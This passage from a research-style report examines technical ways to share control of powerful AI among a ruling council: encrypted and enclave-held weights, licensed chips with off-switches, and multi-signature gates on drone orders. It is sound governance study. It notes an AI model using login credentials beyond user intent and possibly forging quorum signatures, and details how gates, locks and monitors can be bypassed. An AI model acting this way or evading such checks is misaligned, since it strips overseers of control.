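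An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes a few hundredths of a second per token. Even the fastest method in the table would need about 32 hours for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The method's times also exclude delivery of the one-time keys. For a model this size, the keys come to about 1.4 terabytes per query and take around 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network, ten times as long as the query's calculation. The four rows come from different machines and security assumptions, so small differences between them mean little.

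The newer *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made the fastest system in the table 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and shrank its keys by 20% to 24%. If the 1.5-fold speedup carried over to a model with 70 billion weights, each token would still take well over a minute. That might be acceptable for a council seeking advice on a treaty, but it is too slow for flying drones.

Rival rulers would also need stronger protection against one another than most of these systems provide. Of the 62 systems, 55 are secure only if the parties follow the procedure correctly, even if they try to learn one another's secrets. Only four clearly defend against parties who break the rules, and that protection adds overhead. Researchers have mostly been trying to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model, rather than to share control of the model. In Ma and colleagues' standard set-up, the weights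 are public. Under joint control, the weights would have to be secret-shared too, which Das and colleagues note makes multiplying by them more demanding.

Splitting by layers offers less privacy than joint computation, since each party sees the activations its neighbour sends. According to Das and colleagues, attackers have reconstructed users' inputs from such activations.

### Running a model on encrypted weights

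Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Anyone could store the encrypted weights and run the model. The keyholders share the decryption key, and a quorum of them decrypts each answer. Because the keyholders don't have to take part in the calculation, this needs far less communication than joint computation. A defector who takes the encrypted weights can run the model but can't read its output.

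The keyholders have to know what they are decrypting. Otherwise, whoever runs the model could pass off the encrypted weights as an answer, and a quorum that decrypted them would hand over the whole model.

Encrypted arithmetic is slow partly because of an operation called bootstrapping. In CKKS, a common encryption scheme for AI, each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications. Bootstrapping restores that capacity, but it takes a lot of computation and has to be done repeatedly.

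The newest systems are much faster than those of a year or two ago. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported processing a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in about six minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. An earlier method took more than 27 minutes on the same task. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

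These times cover only reading the prompt, not writing a reply. Both systems encrypt only the prompt, so whoever owns the computer can read the weights. Shared control would require encrypting the weights too. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra, slow step that isn't needed when one of them is unencrypted, so a jointly owned model would run more slowly than these systems.

### An enclave that opens for a quorum

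A secure enclave runs the model on ordinary numbers, without encrypted arithmetic. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and each keyholder has a share of the decryption key. Before releasing a share, a keyholder asks the chip for an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. If enough keyholders are satisfied and release their shares, the enclave combines them into the key, decrypts the weights inside the chip and runs the model.

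The program the quorum approved might erase the weights after one job or require new approvals every day. If it does neither, that one approval covers every later use. A defector outside the enclave has only an encrypted file, but anyone who breaks into the enclave gets the complete model.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, described this use of enclaves as hypothetical and called for a first demonstration. They were unsure whether the enclave in Nvidia's H100 could reliably prove the chip's identity or what data it was processing. Most enclaves on AI chips didn't extend across several chips, which is a serious gap because large models need many. Outsiders had done little testing of these enclaves, though they had found many potential weaknesses in the older ones on ordinary processors.

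Reuel and colleagues also regarded the other methods as unfinished. They wanted more trials of splitting the model by layers, since few people had worked on it for shared control. For joint and encrypted computation, they asked for demonstrations aimed at control rather than privacy, and for ways to reduce the slowdown, which they estimated at about a hundredfold. Das and colleagues more recently estimated a slowdown of between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold for a model with 70 billion weights.

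Enclaves are now used for large models. Google's Private AI Compute runs models such as Gemini inside enclaves on Google's own AI chips, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). That service has a single owner, though, and does not require a quorum's approval. An enclave is still the most plausible way for a council to get quick answers from a large model while keeping each member from reading the weights. The council would rely on the chip's manufacturer as much as on cryptography.

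### Models that fail without a small secret part

An enclave can't protect a model that has already left it, so Wang and colleagues built protection into the model. Their method, ADALOC, picks out a small set of weights that the model depends on heavily, stores them separately and sets them to zero in the main file. Without these weights, an image classifier got only 1.02% of answers right on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories where guessing would get 1%. Putting the weights back restored the model in one step.

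The owner makes all later updates only to the secret weights, so the rest of the file never changes and the lock keeps working. Some earlier locks broke when the owner updated the model, which could then reach accuracy as high as 87% without the key.

A council could secret-share this small set of weights much more easily than a whole model, and Martic and colleagues' results give some hope that a small part can be hard to replace. But Wang and colleagues tested networks such as ResNet-152 and BERT, which are far smaller than current language models. They cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct missing weights, but a thief needs only weights that work as well as the originals, and can look for those by retraining. And once a quorum restores the secret part on an ordinary computer, anyone with access to that computer can copy the complete model.

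### Spare copies and rival models

All these locks protect a model only while no complete copy exists elsewhere. If one company trained the model before the owners divided it, that company may still have the original. Training also leaves backups, because developers regularly save the whole model in case a computer fails. Blagoev and colleagues put such a backup at about 700 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, which would fit on a single hard drive. As with old key shares, nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

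Dividing the model before training begins would be safest. Joint and encrypted computation are far too slow to train a large model, so the owners would have to split it by layers or use enclaves.

A stolen model does more lasting damage than a stolen key. The council can replace a stolen signing key, but a stolen model keeps working even after the owners change their keys, and they can protect only later versions. The thief can also give copies to people who could not have broken the protection themselves.

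The lock also loses its value once somebody has another model that is just as good. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, state this limit for their own lock, which is meant to stop people from retraining a published model for new purposes. They assume the attacker has much less computing power than it would take to train an equal model. An attacker with enough computing power could train one from scratch, or use a broadly similar amount to train a new model to imitate the locked one's answers.

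Members of a ruling council could normally see those answers, and might well have access to that much computing power. A veto over the shared model would then delay a determined member for as long as it takes to train a replacement. The replacement still could not command the council's drones if they obeyed only orders with three signatures.

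## Chips that run only with joint approval

A council member who steals the shared model, or trains a replacement, needs a great many AI chips. If the chips work only while a quorum approves, the member can't use them alone. A lock on the chips also covers models the council doesn't know about.

### A licence for every chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block performs a minor task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has usage allowance left.

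The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and sends back the result, called a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. A licence for 1,000 operations lets the block do its job 1,000 times before it stops. A real licence would last much longer, perhaps days.

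The random number prevents people from using a licence twice. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block every day for five years. They would receive about 36 trillion licences in total, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matched any of the old ones would be about one in 10²⁵.

The blocks take up little space on the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

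With thousands of blocks on a chip, an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same on the next chip. In other computer systems, one successful attack is usually enough. An attacker might try to make a block skip its check with a well-timed jolt of voltage, or rewire it with an ion beam, but the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for most ion beams.

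Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret group with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that designs and makes chips is a more ambitious goal, but it is the one that matters if the keyholders are rulers. The paper relies on size estimates and an analysis of possible attacks rather than tests on a manufactured chip.

### Why silence turns the chips off

A smuggler can easily defeat an off-switch that needs a signal by disconnecting the chips from the internet and putting them in a shielded room. Petrie's chips need a steady supply of licences to run, so isolating them shuts them down.

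If one authority signs the licences, it alone decides whether the chips run. If each licence needs three signatures from a council of five, one or two members cannot keep the chips running on their own, and any three can stop them by not signing. The blocks would not need a new design if the council used a threshold signature.

Petrie recommends a quorum for a narrower reason, to make it harder for a thief to steal the authoriser's key and issue unlimited licences. Petrie doesn't specify who should authorise chips, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement, and suggests that later versions could require approval from several independent parties.

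Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider using licences to give rival blocs of states a veto, so that each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power. They expect blocs to use this mostly as leverage, for example to make a leading state slow down or share its technology. They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. All those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled, but one friendly state could keep a dangerous project running.

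Once a chip leaves the factory, nobody can replace the public key built into its wiring, not even the council. This has advantages for the council, but it also means that if thieves obtain enough shares to sign, the council can't tell its existing chips to accept a new key. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. If the council lost a signing key, the chips that depend on it would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup must also be guarded.

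The council may also find it hard to tell whose chips it is licensing. In the main design, the request is a random number and the chip stores no secret, so a request does not prove which chip it came from. A member could submit requests from hidden chips in the name of registered ones. The council could still limit the total by counting licences. Another version of the block puts an identity number in each request, so the licence works only on that block.

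The licence also does not restrict what the chip does. Three members might approve a data centre for medical research, and its operator could then run a stolen model there. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular models or tasks, but the chip would need some way to recognise them.

### A small computer that checks the large one

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip that could require joint approval to run. A small computer, the guarantee processor, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules. A sealed enclosure protects against tampering. In the most secure version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into the AI chip. The processor can also encrypt data leaving the AI chip so that only approved chips can read it, which would make a model's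 weights harder to steal.

Petrie's blocks count operations, so a member could also leave licensed chips switched on but idle, save up their allowances and use them after breaking with the council. A clock in the guarantee processor can prevent this by making licences expire even if no one has used them. If the device counts operations instead, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of how much people use their chips.

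The processor could, for example, limit the computation used to train a model. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and each chip can count only its own operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip attach a record to the data it sends, listing how much work every contributing chip has done. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed along only a total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With a separate entry for each chip, A gets the correct total of 3,000.

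Someone could evade the limit by stopping a training run just below it, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a supposedly new run as ordinary data. To slow this down, the processor could hold outside data for three months before anyone can use it. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations, a model that needed 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

Other rules are much harder to turn into a program. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip could not easily detect whether it was being used to fly a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. The keyholders could approve such uses case by case, but they would have to find out for themselves what the applicant really intended.

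The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties on its list sign them. The number needed may depend on how important the change is. To make owners install the new rules, a licence can specify the oldest version it will work with. An update can also change the list of signers, so a council can replace a dead member or a stolen key, which would not be possible with a key built into the wiring. But if three of five members can approve such an update, they can also remove the other two.

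If the signers can't agree on anything, all the chips may stop, including those that hospitals and power stations use. Aarne and Petrie suggest fallback rules that would always let small groups of chips run any program. These rules have to be permanent to offer much protection, but Petrie and Aarne warn that this would make any security flaw in them hard to fix.

### Proving good behaviour and preventing bad behaviour

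A guarantee processor can verify that a chip has followed a rule or prevent the chip from breaking it. For verification, the processor signs a certificate that the owner can show to others without revealing their own data or program. The owner can stop providing certificates at any time, so the others need some way to punish an owner who does.

Prevention needs a stronger enclosure than verification, because the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor, not just show marks of tampering that an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of fine wires in the walls, with a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off. If someone cuts the mesh, a burst of voltage burns out the chip. A more experimental version uses a small amount of material that gets extremely hot when ignited.

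Prevention also works on chips that inspectors can't find. A government could secretly move some chips to another data centre and report them stolen, which would give it an excuse for having no certificates to show for them. Chips with enforced rules would still not run forbidden work there.

Even so, Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably make an agreement between states more stable than enforcement would, provided it dealt with the dangers that led to the agreement. With verification, if one state broke the rules, the others could stop following them too. With enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way round the lock could refuse to sign any changes, and everyone else's chips would remain restricted.

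The argument is weaker for five people who share command of one country. States have time to respond because turning an advantage in AI into a military victory takes a while. Aarne and Petrie accept that prevention would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, but they did not find that plausible in 2025. But a coup can succeed in hours, and the losers may have no forces left to retaliate with.

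### What people have built, and what Congress may require

Many of the parts needed for such chips exist. According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest US government rating for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken into them, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could. AI chips are harder to enclose than these devices because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and tools may fit through the openings that let it escape. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their own system that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements can help verify what kind of work a chip is doing, but they do not stop the work.

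It may be possible to add a simpler lock to existing chips by changing their firmware, the basic software that controls a device, so that they need a new licence from time to time. This lock would be weaker than a purpose-built one, because an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised firmware by jolting its voltage at the right moment. It would also leave the manufacturer with great power, because the chips would run only firmware that the manufacturer had signed, and it could sign a version that ignored the council.

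The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch people who smuggle advanced chips to China. The bill would require tracking chips, which is much less than requiring joint approval to run them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Periodic inspections could be enough, so the chips might not need any new hardware. Rehman objects that the bill does not require the inspections to be random, since random inspections would give owners less chance to hide the evidence.

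By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). They had not yet published the final text. That week, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which can help the US government audit where the chips are.

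Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking (as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

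Tracking could still help a later system of locks. Aarne and Petrie want a register of chips and their owners, and suggest that a chip could lose its licence if it was not at its registered location. But under the American bill, one government would decide how to track the chips and would not gain the power to turn them off.

### Old chips and secret factories

A lock on new chips doesn't affect chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all leading designs. It would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to outnumber old ones so heavily that the old ones were no longer useful for training leading models. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly.

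Replacing a part that data centres already swap, such as the network card, could be faster. Aarne and Petrie would also register old chips, inspect the larger groups and recall some chips to add locks. They expect a census to find most of the chips, because fairly few companies own them and those companies keep records. Secret government stocks would be much harder to find. Running a stolen model takes fewer chips than training a new one, so a council member with a stolen model could still be dangerous with old chips that were no longer useful for training.

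Someone could also make chips without locks in a secret factory. Leading chips need rare machines and suppliers in several countries, and in 2025 no state could make them alone. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the factories and machines, with inspectors from each bloc on site and intelligence agencies looking for anything hidden. They also suggest locking the machines that make guarantee processors to produce only the approved design unless an international official permits another.

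An approved factory could secretly produce faulty locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If there were 1,000 faulty devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 100 faulty devices it would be about 10%, and with one it would be 0.1%. Sampling is therefore useful against somebody who needs thousands of unlocked chips to train a model. It offers little protection against theft of a model's weights, since one faulty device may be enough to copy them.

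### Locks made by rivals

The designer of the lock could leave a secret way to open it, or a way to shut down other people's chips. Publishing the design would help, but experts can miss a subtle flaw, and physical protections are harder to check than software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the lock together and justify each choice to one another. If they distrust each other too much for that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and stop if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would be useless without a matching weakness in the other. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Smaller countries could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs were not working together.

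Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, for example if it raised the cost of security from 5% to 10%. The larger drawback is that either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor produce a wrong result. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version with three processors, which acts on any result that at least two of them produce. No single processor can then stop the device, but two corrupt manufacturers could control it. Both versions need a part that compares the results, and everyone has to trust the enclosure around that part.

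Rival blocs could instead make the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make them as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for the guarantee processor itself, because a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

These arrangements work best with two blocs that can each make their own parts. The five members of a ruling council would probably not each have their own chip industry. They might all have to buy from the same company, and a member with influence over that company could have an advantage that the others would find very hard to detect.

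## Requiring several approvals for an order

Locks on weights and chips determine whether a model can run, but not whose orders it follows. If a council requires three members to approve a data centre, one member might still be able to give the model orders alone. The council therefore needs to require three signatures for orders as well.

### From a request to a drone in the air

Suppose a general wants 200 drones to guard a port for a night. The general's staff write the request, and three members read and sign it. A command system sends the signed order to the drones. A small processor between each drone's radio and motors acts as the gate and checks the signatures. If they are valid, the drone takes off, and a log records the order, the signatures and what the drone does.

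The signed text needs a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise, someone could keep a copy of the order and use its three genuine signatures to send the drones back to the port a month later.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* separates these steps because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The gate may reject an approved order, for example because the order has expired. Drones may take off without any approval if a command can reach the motors some other way. To find out who has power over an action, the paper lists every route to it and the parties each route depends on. In its notation, a group *X* can cause the action if Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one route *w*, where Req(*w*) is the set of parties that *w* requires.

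One of its examples is a device that makes digital signatures. Normally, one party sends the command and another controls the gate and the signing, so the two have to cooperate. But a maintenance company can install software that signs without using the gate. The smallest groups that can produce a signature are therefore the two normal parties together, or the maintenance company alone. A contractor who updates the drones' software could likewise control the council's forces alone, so the gate has to be on every path to the motors, including test modes, repair ports and software updates.

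Someone can also defeat a gate without going round it. The paper distinguishes four methods, which might work on the drones like this:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the rule | An update lowers the number of signatures from three to one |
| Supplying everything the gate checks | One office controls three members' signing keys |
| Disabling the check | A maintenance command makes the gate accept every order |
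| Going round the gate | A test mode starts the motors directly |

Designers have to check for each of these separately. For instance, every order might be sent to the gate, but the gate might accept them all.

The log may be the only way for the two members who did not sign to find out what the others ordered. Control of the log is separate from control of the drones. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes who can keep, suppress and certify the records of its software releases without changing who can release the software. The council could send every member a copy of each entry, so that the three who gave an order could not delete the evidence. But a log only helps if there is time to act on it. Reviewing a model's activity afterwards works mainly against someone who needs many harmful responses from it, as Davidson and colleagues point out, but in an army one may be enough.

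### Two approvals from one office

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* describes two versions of a company whose written rule requires two of its three managers to approve each payment. In the first, one department handles lost passwords for all three managers, so it can reset two of their passwords, log in as both and supply both approvals. In the second, each manager has independent control of their own login, and a separate department releases the money. Any two managers can then make a payment together with the release department, which gives three possible groups, and nobody can make a payment alone.

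The council could have the same problem. If one ministry issues replacement keys for two of the five members, it needs only one more signature to command the drones, and if it issues them for three, it needs none. The council can't refuse to replace keys, because members will lose them. It could require three signatures for each replacement and have the gate wait several days before accepting the new key, to give the real owner time to object.

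Employees of Havenlon, a security company, wrote the paper and also applied its method to the company's own product. The product's normal route needs five independent parties, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three. The payment example and the others are hypothetical, so they don't show how common these weaknesses are. The method also depends on a complete list of routes, so the answer may be wrong if the analyst overlooks one, such as a repair port.

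### Two-person rules in AI companies

AI companies already use joint approval, though mainly for access to model weights rather than for orders. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, from July 2023, recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. By May 2025, Anthropic had an automated system of this kind for its weights. It required employees to use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from February 2026, lists the same control for weights and other sensitive resources.

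This approval requirement mostly protects against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. Anthropic states that its security for model weights is not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have continuing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes the people who would make the requests.

A rule about weights also doesn't limit what people can ask a running model to do. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, refuses fewer requests. Users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on approved networks. These conditions limit who can use the model, but they don't require a second person to approve each order. In February 2026, Anthropic was not monitoring how people used it.

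*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter security. This voluntary standard is a first draft, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May. It aims to protect AI models against the most capable states, which might spend up to $1 billion on an operation and assign 1,000 experts to it. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. For the weights, at least one approver would be a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting. The system would enforce the rule either by splitting a secret between the approvers or by requiring both approvals in software. Two authorised people would also have to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems.

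The draft builds on general NIST guidance about dual authorisation, which suggests rotating the approvers to make it harder for two of them to conspire. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends on an immediate response. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from an American research organisation, recommends encrypting the weights of deployed models and limiting access according to people's roles. Role-based limits can still leave one senior person with access that doesn't require anyone else's approval.

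On paper, these rules seem to bind the chief executive. Anthropic's applies to "any employee", and Thiergart and colleagues would give every position in the company a vetting level. In practice, a chief executive may be able to dismiss an approver who says no, or tell engineers to remove the control. The draft standard also lets each organisation choose which commands need two approvals. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes a chief executive who can request access to the weights, and Anthropic did not design its security to stop sophisticated insiders.

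Davidson and colleagues want such rules to bind senior executives. They suggest that in a single national AI project, the legislature might have to approve appointments to and removals from the top positions. Similarly, a company could bar its chief executive from dismissing approvers without an outside body's consent.

The company's approval rule would also have to cover fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Technical staff do this often, and it can remove a model's safeguards. If two people must approve access to an unrestricted model but one researcher can make another by fine-tuning, that researcher can get around the requirement. Davidson and colleagues think this problem needs more research. They also suggest that companies could avoid making unrestricted models, except for particular tests, and perhaps delete them afterwards.

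### Who could give an army its orders

Davidson and colleagues want to ensure that no individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. Senior officers could command large groups only through their human subordinates. If 20 officers had 50 drones each, a general who needed 500 drones for a coup would have to win over ten officers. But any officer could misuse their own 50 drones without anyone else's approval.

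Alternatively, the machines could act as one force, and only when several senior people have approved the order. No one acting alone could then use even one drone. But if the rule required three approvals, a general with a key would need to win over only two people instead of ten, and could then use all 1,000 drones. Senior people may also have more to gain from a coup than junior officers. Combining the two systems would make a plot harder, since the general would need both the approvals and the officers, but it would also slow every legitimate order.

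Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more approvals for larger changes in strategic objectives, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders. A judge could then stop an order but not give one. This would work only if the system held each order until the court had ruled. An hour's delay might be acceptable before moving drones to another city, but not when missiles are on their way.

The council might therefore require the delay only for operations at home, where the danger of a coup is greatest. Davidson and colleagues also raise a stricter rule, which they call more speculative. It would bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens and leave any uprising to human soldiers. Both rules require somebody to decide whether the people in front of the drones are citizens or foreign invaders.

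### Millions of actions a day

A missile crew may wait years for a single order, but an army of drones acts constantly. Suppose the drones take a million actions a day, and a council member needs ten seconds to read and sign each one. In eight hours, each member could sign 2,880 actions, so the five members could produce 14,400 signatures. At three signatures per action, that is enough to approve 4,800 actions, or about 0.5% of the total.

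People also become careless well before they run out of time. Anthropic's coding agent usually has to ask the employee using it before running a command that isn't on their approved list. In its February report, Anthropic said this check seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because almost all the commands are harmless, so people stop expecting trouble. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

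Anthropic has another AI model check some of the agent's work. In a test, this model caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. In real use it raises about 10,000 alarms a week. Other AI tools remove common false alarms and summarise the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A council could handle its orders in a similar way, but its members would then depend on AI systems to select the orders that deserved attention. Whoever trained or configured those systems could hide an order from the members.

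The council could instead approve actions in bulk by signing standing mandates. For example, it might order the drones to patrol a stretch of coast until Friday and let them decide how. The gate could easily enforce limits on the area, the time and the number of drones, but limits that depend on words such as "hostile" or "necessary" would be much harder to enforce.

Suppose three of the five members sign a mandate to protect government buildings from armed groups. The next day, drones surround the offices of a fourth member, whose bodyguards carry guns. The signatures are valid, though nobody signed an order against the fourth member. The outcome depends on who wrote "armed groups" into the mandate and who decided that it included the bodyguards. If one member's staff write all the mandates, that member may have far more power than the others, even though each member has one key.

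Davidson and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with the written rules that AI systems follow. If the AI tries to do what the people who wrote the rules meant, those people gain too much power, because they may have had intentions that no other reader could detect. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts can't do this today because people would not obey a sufficiently unreasonable ruling. If a supreme court claimed the government's powers for itself, the army would probably ignore it, but machines that always deferred to the court would obey. If the AI judges the text for itself, people could exploit loopholes that the writers had not foreseen.

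Davidson and colleagues do not choose among these. They most firmly advise searching in advance for difficult cases, including absurd ones, and testing how the AI handles them. A council could do this before signing a mandate. Each member's advisers would look for ways the drones could follow it to the letter and still harm that member. This would probably have caught the problem with the bodyguards, but the advisers would not think of everything.

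Mandates that expire quickly also limit the damage. Suppose one member has died and the other four are evenly split. A mandate that lasts until three members revoke it will continue, but one that needs three signatures for renewal will end. Short mandates would require the council to meet more often, and some forces might stop working during a dispute.

Somebody could also split a big decision into small ones. If moving 1,000 drones to the capital needs four signatures and moving 100 needs three, a plotter with only three signatures could move 100 on each of ten days. To prevent this, the gate could count the drones already in the capital as well as those in the latest order. Other plans would be harder to spot by counting. Davidson and colleagues note that some misuse of AI becomes visible only across many sessions, each of which looks harmless.

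### A separate gate or an obedient model

Developers could train the model itself to obey only orders that a quorum has approved, instead of building a gate. Davidson and colleagues suggest a version of this for AI research. Some tasks, such as training a model without safeguards, can be part of honest safety work or of preparations for a coup. A model could refuse to help with them until several people have explicitly agreed.

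Such a model could assess what an order means, and might detect that the "armed group" works for a council member or that ten small troop movements add up to a siege. But this relies on its training carrying over to untested situations and on nobody finding wording that tricks it. Anyone who obtained the weights might be able to train the rule away, and a hidden loyalty could make the model ignore the rule for one person. The model would also need a reliable way to check signatures, since anyone can type that three members have agreed.

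A separate gate avoids these problems because it runs a short, fixed program that experts from every faction can inspect. It will block any unsigned order, however persuasive. It works only if the designers have found every path to the weapons, the members' keys are really under separate control, and no one person can change the gate's software. The gate also checks only signatures, so it would pass on an order to massacre civilians if three members had signed it.

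Davidson and colleagues favour simple mechanisms for emergencies. They want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control that runs on fixed programming, so that it does not depend on a neural network responding correctly to a new situation. For everyday orders, a council could use both a gate that blocks orders without enough signatures and a model that refuses signed orders that are clearly unlawful.

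The model must not be able to reach the signing keys. If the members kept their keys on computers the model could operate, it might be able to produce the three signatures itself, and the gate would accept them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, had very occasionally used login credentials in ways its user did not intend.

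## Who holds the keys and how many must agree

Software can already count signatures reliably. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* tested a program with three signers on 1,000 approvals in each of seven set-ups. The program rejected every approval that had too few signatures and caught attempts to count one signer's key twice. It also distinguished missing signatures from invalid ones, which helps an operator tell whether an approval is merely short of signatures or someone is attacking the system.

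Whoever sets up a shared-key system must decide who gets a key and how many keys each action needs. Those choices determine who has power, and there is little experience to guide them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates joint approval of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and reports that no prototype exists.

### A plan with numbers in it

Under Forethought's plan for an international AI project, countries would own shares and vote in proportion to them. The philosopher William MacAskill published the plan in January 2026 as unfinished work, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

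| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, which buy in stages | 23% |

Countries stay in good standing if they don't attack members and don't train very large models without permission. Companies can buy some of the remaining 23%, but they get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone with its share of at least 52% of the votes. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting what values it may have. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States can therefore veto a major decision, and so can any four founders together.

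The United States could have more than 52% of the votes, since some of the other shares carry none. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The same would be true while that 23% was unsold, if unsold shares don't vote. Only the six-founder requirement would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it. Taken literally, the draft could let the United States amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission is probably an oversight, but it would change who controls the project.

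The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

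For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply the votes instead, so European members could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate, and the new terms that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40%. MacAskill's draft treaty also calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might need its partners much less than it did in 1973 and have less reason to give up votes.

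### When the votes and the keys disagree

Any six founders in MacAskill's plan can decrypt the weights, whatever their shares, so New Zealand's key would count for as much as the American one. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests Shamir's secret sharing as the method.

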